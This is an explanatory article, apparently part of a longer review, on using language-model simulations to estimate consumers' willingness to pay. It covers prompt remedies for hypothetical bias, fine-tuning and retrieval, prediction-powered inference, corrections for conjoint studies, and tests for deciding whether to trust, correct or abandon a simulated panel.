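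Maier and colleagues wrote the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They also expect it to fail for products that people have rarely discussed online. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and others for a consultancy, PyMC Labs, so a test by an outside team would be valuable.

The method measures purchase intent, not willingness to pay (WTP). A $5 toothbrush and a $50 one could both have an average rating of 4, and the ratings wouldn't show how demand would change if either price rose by a dollar. The simulated ratings differed more between products than people's did, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is less prone to positive answers. But the human participants paid nothing, so there are no purchases to compare with, and the simulated ratings could equally be exaggerating the differences between products.

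### Remedies for hypothetical bias

Economists have spent decades testing ways to make people's hypothetical answers more realistic, such as cheap talk scripts, oaths and questions about certainty. No one appears to have published a test of these methods on a language model's willingness to pay. Researchers have tried other changes to prompts, including the unblinding and self-blinding described earlier, but these address ambiguous questions and sycophancy.

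In the closest trial, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala (2025) slightly reworded sensitive questions and compared three models' answers with those of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The new wording brought two models closer to the human answers. Chapala also measured whether the answers had become less socially desirable, since rewording a question can change a model's answers without reducing social desirability bias.

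The same problem would arise with cheap talk, a script telling the model that people overstate what they would pay. The script would probably lower the model's answers, because it strongly hints that lower answers are right. To find out whether the answers had become more realistic, a researcher would need two goods with known payments: one for which people overstate their WTP, such as a charitable gift, and one for which they don't. If the script lowered both answers by the same percentage, the model would just be following the hint.

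A researcher who wanted to correct a model's answers with a cheap talk script would have to decide which script to use. In a review of choice experiments, Xhakollari and colleagues found that these scripts differ greatly in length, wording, structure and effectiveness, and that only a minority of articles make the script available. A researcher who tried several scripts on a model and kept the one with the most plausible result would be prompt hacking.

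The effect of a cheap talk script can be brief even in people. For *Hypothetical Bias Mitigation in Choice Experiments*, Howard, Roe and Nisbet (2019) surveyed Ohio residents online about policies to reduce algae in Lake Erie. The script made respondents more sensitive to price at first, but the effect faded as they made more choices. Honesty priming, which exposes people to words about honesty before the survey, did not work. With a model, a researcher could easily avoid the fading by starting a new conversation for every choice and repeating the script each time.

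Remedies that make the answer count are harder to transfer, because a model has no money to lose. A prompt can claim that payment is real, but the available evidence suggests that models don't respond to such claims as people do:

- *Effort.* *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 models tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Offering a model money did not systematically change its accuracy, and neither did telling it to behave like a human participant.
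- *Consistency.* *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) removed the payment scheme from its prompts. This lowered the consistency of a GPT model's choices between risky options by only 0.004, on an index where 1 is perfect consistency. Raising the stakes by up to 1,000 times made a Qwen model's choices less consistent.
- *Cooperation.* *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) changed the units of the payoffs in games, with no consequence for anyone. This moved a Grok model's cooperation by up to 0.636, where 1 would be a change from never cooperating to always cooperating. The five models tested often moved in opposite directions, whereas raising real stakes usually has a modest effect on people.

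These experiments suggest that adding "you will really have to pay" to a prompt may have no effect on one model and a large, unhelpful effect on another, although none of them measured WTP.

### Giving the model human data

Supplying human data has worked better. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI*, the March 2026 study of willingness to accept (WTA) for digital services and other goods, found that fine-tuning and retrieval further improved accuracy once models had detailed personal information. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of records for those most relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Changing the temperature or the prompting strategy helped only marginally.

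The trial registration *LLM Agents Predicting the Valuation of Goods* (Enriquez, Kazinnik and Nguyen, 2024) appears to describe the same project. The researchers planned to use about 10,000 observations, mostly from an earlier survey by Coyle and Nguyen, and to give the models each person's characteristics and valuations of other goods. If someone would want $80 to give up Facebook, that figure is a much more useful clue to what she would want for giving up Instagram than her age and income are.

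This would help explain why personal information improves some simulations and not others. People's earlier heating choices greatly improved the simulation by Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, whereas the simulation by Choi and colleagues, which used 65 background answers, seldom produced the exact amount a person would pay for a concert. The polling company Verasight gave GPT-5 each participant's voting record and answer to a related question, and let it reason before answering. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the simulation still did not consistently reproduce the real survey, and extra information sometimes made it less accurate. Closely related answers are therefore more useful than a long profile, but researchers still need to test whether they improve a simulation.

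Wei and Wang (2025) propose building digital twins of consumers with both fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning on what a person has written teaches the model that person's stable tastes and habits, and retrieval supplies information about the current situation. A firm's choice between the two may depend on how often its data change, since it can add a new record to a searchable collection immediately but has to retrain a fine-tuned model to include it.

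*LLM Time Machines* reports that models' valuations of digital goods were also similar to people's and followed similar patterns over time. The human valuations came from experiments designed to give participants a reason to answer truthfully, run with representative US samples between 2016 and 2024. The study suggests using models to estimate values for years without a survey. Extrapolating is riskier than matching known years, particularly if the models' training data included reports of the earlier experiments.

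These results concern willingness to accept (WTA), the amount people would take to give something up. WTA and willingness to pay (WTP) are at best slightly correlated for the same good, so a model that predicts one well may predict the other poorly. The best evidence on fine-tuning for WTP comes from Brand and colleagues, who found that training on old surveys helped with new toothpaste flavours and laptop features but not with tablets. A firm can't know in advance which of these cases its own product resembles, or tell from a fine-tuned model's answers when they are wrong.

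### Adding back the average error

Statistical corrections avoid this difficulty by measuring the model's error directly. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs a model's predictions for a large group and real answers from a small random sample of that group. The corrected average is

(1/*N*) Σ *ŷ*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ),

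where *ŷ* is a predicted answer, *y* a real one, *N* the number of simulated people and *n* the number of real ones. The first part is the simulated average. The second is the average difference between what the real people answered and what the model predicted for those same people.

Suppose a firm simulates all 10,000 customers on its mailing list and gets an average WTP of $12.00. It then surveys 100 of them, chosen at random. Their real answers average $8.30, and the model's predictions for the same 100 people average $11.80. The corrected estimate is

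$12.00 + ($8.30 − $11.80) = $8.50.

The survey alone would have given an estimate of $8.30. The 10,000 simulated answers raised it by only 20 cents, because the model predicted that the 100 people in the survey would pay 20 cents less than the average customer. If the model had predicted $12.00 for everyone, the simulated answers would not have changed the estimate: $12.00 + ($8.30 − $12.00) = $8.30.

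### When the correction makes an estimate more precise

The correction removes the model's average error, however large it is. The corrected estimate is more precise than the survey alone if the model predicts differences between individuals well enough. For example, correction makes a model's answers exactly right if it overstates everyone's WTP by exactly $4, but a model that predicts the correct average for everyone adds no precision to the survey estimate.

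If *N* is very large, the variance of the corrected estimate is about Var(*y* − *ŷ*) / *n*, compared with Var(*y*) / *n* for the survey alone. The correction therefore improves precision only if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. When predictions are poor, the errors vary more and the correction makes the estimate less precise.

A later version of the method multiplies every prediction by a number *λ* between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses *λ* from the human sample to make the variance as small as possible, so poor predictions get little weight. If *r* is the correlation between predicted and real answers, the smallest possible variance for very large *N* is

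Var(*y*) × (1 − *r*²) / *n*.

The table applies this to 100 real answers with a standard deviation of $5, assuming that the model's predictions vary as much as people's answers. The survey alone would give a standard error of $0.50.

| Correlation between predicted and real answers | Standard error with *λ* = 1 | Standard error with the best *λ* | Number of real answers that would be equally precise |
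|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.71 | $0.50 | 100 |
| 0.2 | $0.63 | $0.49 | 104 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.43 | 133 |
| 0.8 | $0.32 | $0.30 | 278 |

In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. By this calculation, adding thousands of such twins to a survey would help about as much as adding four human participants for every 100 already in it.

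Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found modest gains in practice. They simulated answers to a survey about diet and two opinion questions, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and corrected the results with 100 human answers. Before correction, their four simulation methods had average errors of 35 to 86 percent, compared with 24 percent for crude substitutes such as picking a random answer or reusing what a person had eaten on an earlier day. After correction with the best *λ*, the average error was below 5.5 percent for every method.

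Most of that improvement came from the 100 human answers, which would have given an unbiased estimate by themselves. The simulation added only precision, equivalent to at most 14 percent more human answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers. If a firm had 100 answers and paid $5 for each additional one, the simulation would save it at most about $70.

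### Using human answers twice

A firm with 100 human answers could fine-tune the model on them, use them to correct its results, or split them between the two. Krsteski and colleagues found that using most of them for correction worked best. Fine-tuning can make predictions more accurate, but it doesn't measure the remaining error.

It is a mistake to train a model on the same survey answers that are used to correct its predictions. A model predicts a person's answer unusually well if it was trained on that answer, so its errors in the sample will look smaller than its errors on everyone else. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) therefore requires predictions that don't depend on the answers used to correct them. The paper also explains that a language model can be useful here because ordinary statistical models need past answers to the same questions, and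 many surveys ask new or redesigned ones.

Prediction-powered inference treats the model's output as an approximation of the human answer. *Generative Augmented Inference* argues that this assumption often fails, and instead treats the output as information for predicting the human answer. Suppose a model tends to write enthusiastic descriptions of products that people reject. The descriptions would be useless as substitutes for people's answers, but a method that learned the pattern from human data could still use them to predict those answers.

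### Correcting a conjoint study

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, developed a correction for conjoint studies. They first tested a simpler approach, which was to add simulated choices to 50 real responses about COVID-19 vaccines and analyse them together. Adding more real responses brought the estimates closer to the truth, but adding simulated ones did not, and for most models it made the estimates worse. With 950 simulated responses, the 50 real ones would make up 5 percent of the data.

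One method uses the choice questions that both people and the model have answered to estimate how likely a person is to choose an option, given the product's features and the model's choice. Where only the model has answered, the method replaces its choice with that probability before estimating the value of the features.

Suppose, with invented figures, that option A is a toothpaste with fluoride and costs a dollar more than option B. When the model chose A, 60 percent of people also chose A. When it chose B, 30 percent of people still chose A. Each simulated A now counts as 0.6 of a choice for A and 0.4 of a choice for B. If the model chose A in 900 of 1,000 further questions, the simple share is 90 percent, but the corrected share is

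0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%.

If 60 percent of people chose A regardless of what the model chose, the corrected share would be 60 percent and the model's choice would add no information.

In the vaccine study, this method needed 24.9 to 79.8 percent less human data to reach the same accuracy. A study that would normally require 1,000 human answers could have used about 750 in the worst case and about 200 in the best. GPT-4o gave the largest savings when it reasoned step by step. The method also did better than the alternatives in a second study, on sports cars.

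These savings are much larger than the 14 percent that Krsteski's team found, probably because the tasks differ. In a conjoint study, much of the variation in choices comes from the products, and a model may correctly predict that most people prefer a more effective vaccine even if it can't predict how individuals differ. When the goal is to estimate an average WTP, the only variation a model can help explain is between people.

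Prediction-powered inference can also correct conjoint data. Wang, Zhang and Zhang found that it worked about as well as their own method when products had few features. Their method did better when products had many features, because it adjusts each simulated choice according to the products' features instead of making one adjustment to the combined result.

Neither correction removes hypothetical bias if the people in the sample only said what they would pay. Fine-tuning on survey answers has the same limitation. A firm that can afford only a small human sample should therefore consider using its budget to observe real payments.

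### Wrong people and wrong answers

Random samples of customers are hard to get because many people ignore surveys. For such cases, Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, developed a procedure for deciding what to do with a simulated panel. They divide the panel's error into two parts. The panel may contain the wrong mix of people, and the model may give the wrong answers for the people in it.

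Here is an invented example:

| | Younger customers | Older customers | Average WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real customers | 50% | 50% | |
| Real WTP | $12 | $6 | $9.00 |
| Share of simulated panel | 80% | 20% | |
| Simulated WTP | $14 | $6 | $12.40 |

The simulated average is $3.40 too high. With the panel's mix of ages but customers' real WTP, the average would be 0.8 × $12 + 0.2 × $6 = $10.80, so the wrong mix accounts for $1.80 of the error. The remaining $1.60 comes from the model's answers for younger customers, which are $2 too high and make up 80 percent of the panel's answers.

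The usual remedy for an unrepresentative survey is reweighting, which makes each group count in proportion to its real size. In this example, reweighting would lower the simulated average to $10. That is still a dollar too high because reweighting doesn't change the model's simulated answers for younger customers. Correcting those requires real answers from younger customers.

Tigre and Souto suggest three tests, starting with the cheapest:

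- **Overlap:** The firm compares the ages, incomes and other details of its real customers with those of the panel. If the panel contains hardly anyone like the real customers, no reweighting will rescue it.
- **Agreement between models:** It runs the same panel on several language models. If they disagree about which groups are most interested in the product, the results probably reflect the models more than the customers.
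- **Calibration:** It surveys some real customers and checks, in each group, how much the real answers rise when the simulated answers rise by one unit. A slope of 1 is ideal, and Tigre and Souto accept slopes between 0.5 and 1.5.

The results lead to one of three decisions.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trust the panel | Human answers showing acceptable calibration in every group that matters, as well as good overlap |
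| Correct the panel | Human answers, a complete list of everyone the firm invited to the survey, and a record of who responded |
| Walk away | A serious failure in any test, or no credible way to correct the error |

The first two tests don't require human answers. They can rule out a panel, but passing them is never enough reason to trust it, because even three models that agree perfectly may share the same error.

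A model that adds $4 to everyone's WTP has a slope of exactly 1, so it could pass the calibration test even though every answer is wrong. A firm that wants to know a price therefore also has to compare the average simulated and real answers. Tigre and Souto don't apply their own limits consistently either. In one example, they recommend abandoning the simulated answers at a slope of 0.48, but in an analysis of grocery purchases, they recommend correcting them at slopes of 0.21 to 0.28. They describe the limits as defaults that users should adapt.

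The grocery analysis shows why the decision has to be about a particular group. It used digital twins of 2,058 people, built with GPT-4.1-mini. The twins would buy in 43.1 percent of cases and the real people in 44.1 percent, and the slopes for the full sample were between 0.80 and 0.93, so the panel passed. When the analysis targeted people with incomes of at least $75,000, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28. A supermarket could have trusted the panel's forecast of overall sales but been misled by its forecast for richer customers.

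### Where correction fails

Tigre and Souto's correction extends prediction-powered inference to surveys that some people ignore. It predicts an answer for everyone on the invitation list, then adds the errors observed among people who responded, with more weight for those who were unlikely to respond:

(1/*M*) Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)].

Here *M* is the number of people invited, *m*ᵢ is the predicted answer, *R*ᵢ is 1 if the person responded and 0 if not, and *π*ᵢ is the estimated probability of responding. If people like Ana respond one time in five, the prediction error for her counts five times, once for her and four times for similar people who didn't respond. The firm needs to know whom it invited because it can't estimate anyone's probability of responding from the responses alone.

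The method assumes that respondents and nonrespondents with the same recorded details would give the same answers on average. Tigre and Souto tested this assumption by hiding some real answers in the grocery data. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded details, the corrected purchase rate was off by at most 0.04 percentage points on average. When it depended on the answer itself, the average error was 1.8 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true rate only 4 percent of the time.

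This failure could easily occur in a pricing survey. People who love a product may be more willing to answer questions about it, and the firm never learns what the others would have paid. A larger simulated panel can't solve the problem, because the missing information is about real people. Tigre and Souto recommend either collecting better human data or not proceeding.

An earlier version of Tigre and Souto's correction appeared to remove up to 99 percent of the simulation's error. They later noticed that the term meant to correct the model's answers cancelled out of the equation, whatever its value. The estimates had looked good because they relied mainly on the average of the human answers. A firm could easily be misled in the same way, so anyone testing a correction should compare it with the human sample alone as well as with the uncorrected simulation.

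### A better total and worse subgroups

Correcting the overall average can make the estimates for particular groups worse. Suppose half of a product's customers are men and half are women, and the firm subtracts the average error from everyone's simulated answer:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real WTP | $10 | $7 | $8.50 |
| Simulated WTP | $12 | $7 | $9.50 |
| After subtracting $1 from every answer | $11 | $6 | $8.50 |

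The correction makes the total correct and halves the error for men, but it lowers the estimate for women, which was right, by a dollar. A firm that sells women's razors would have had a more accurate estimate without it.

Tigre and Souto report that one correction of an overall average in Krsteski and colleagues' study, which used real survey data, raised the error for women by 58.5 percent and lowered it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7 percent.

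The solution is to correct each group separately, using human answers from that group, but this quickly becomes expensive. With a standard deviation of $5, an average from 100 people has a standard error of $0.50. Splitting those people into five groups of 20 raises each group's standard error to about $1.12. Good model predictions would reduce these errors somewhat, but models tend to be least accurate for the groups firms have the least data on.

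A demand curve raises a similar problem, since a firm needs the share of buyers at every price. Correcting the share at each price separately could produce an impossible result, such as 52 percent of customers willing to pay $9 and 54 percent willing to pay $10. An analyst can force the curve to fall as the price rises, but then has to account for that assumption when calculating the margin of error. Tigre and Souto leave WTP curves to future work, so for now a firm can use their method to correct an estimate of how many people would buy at one price, but not to decide which price to charge.
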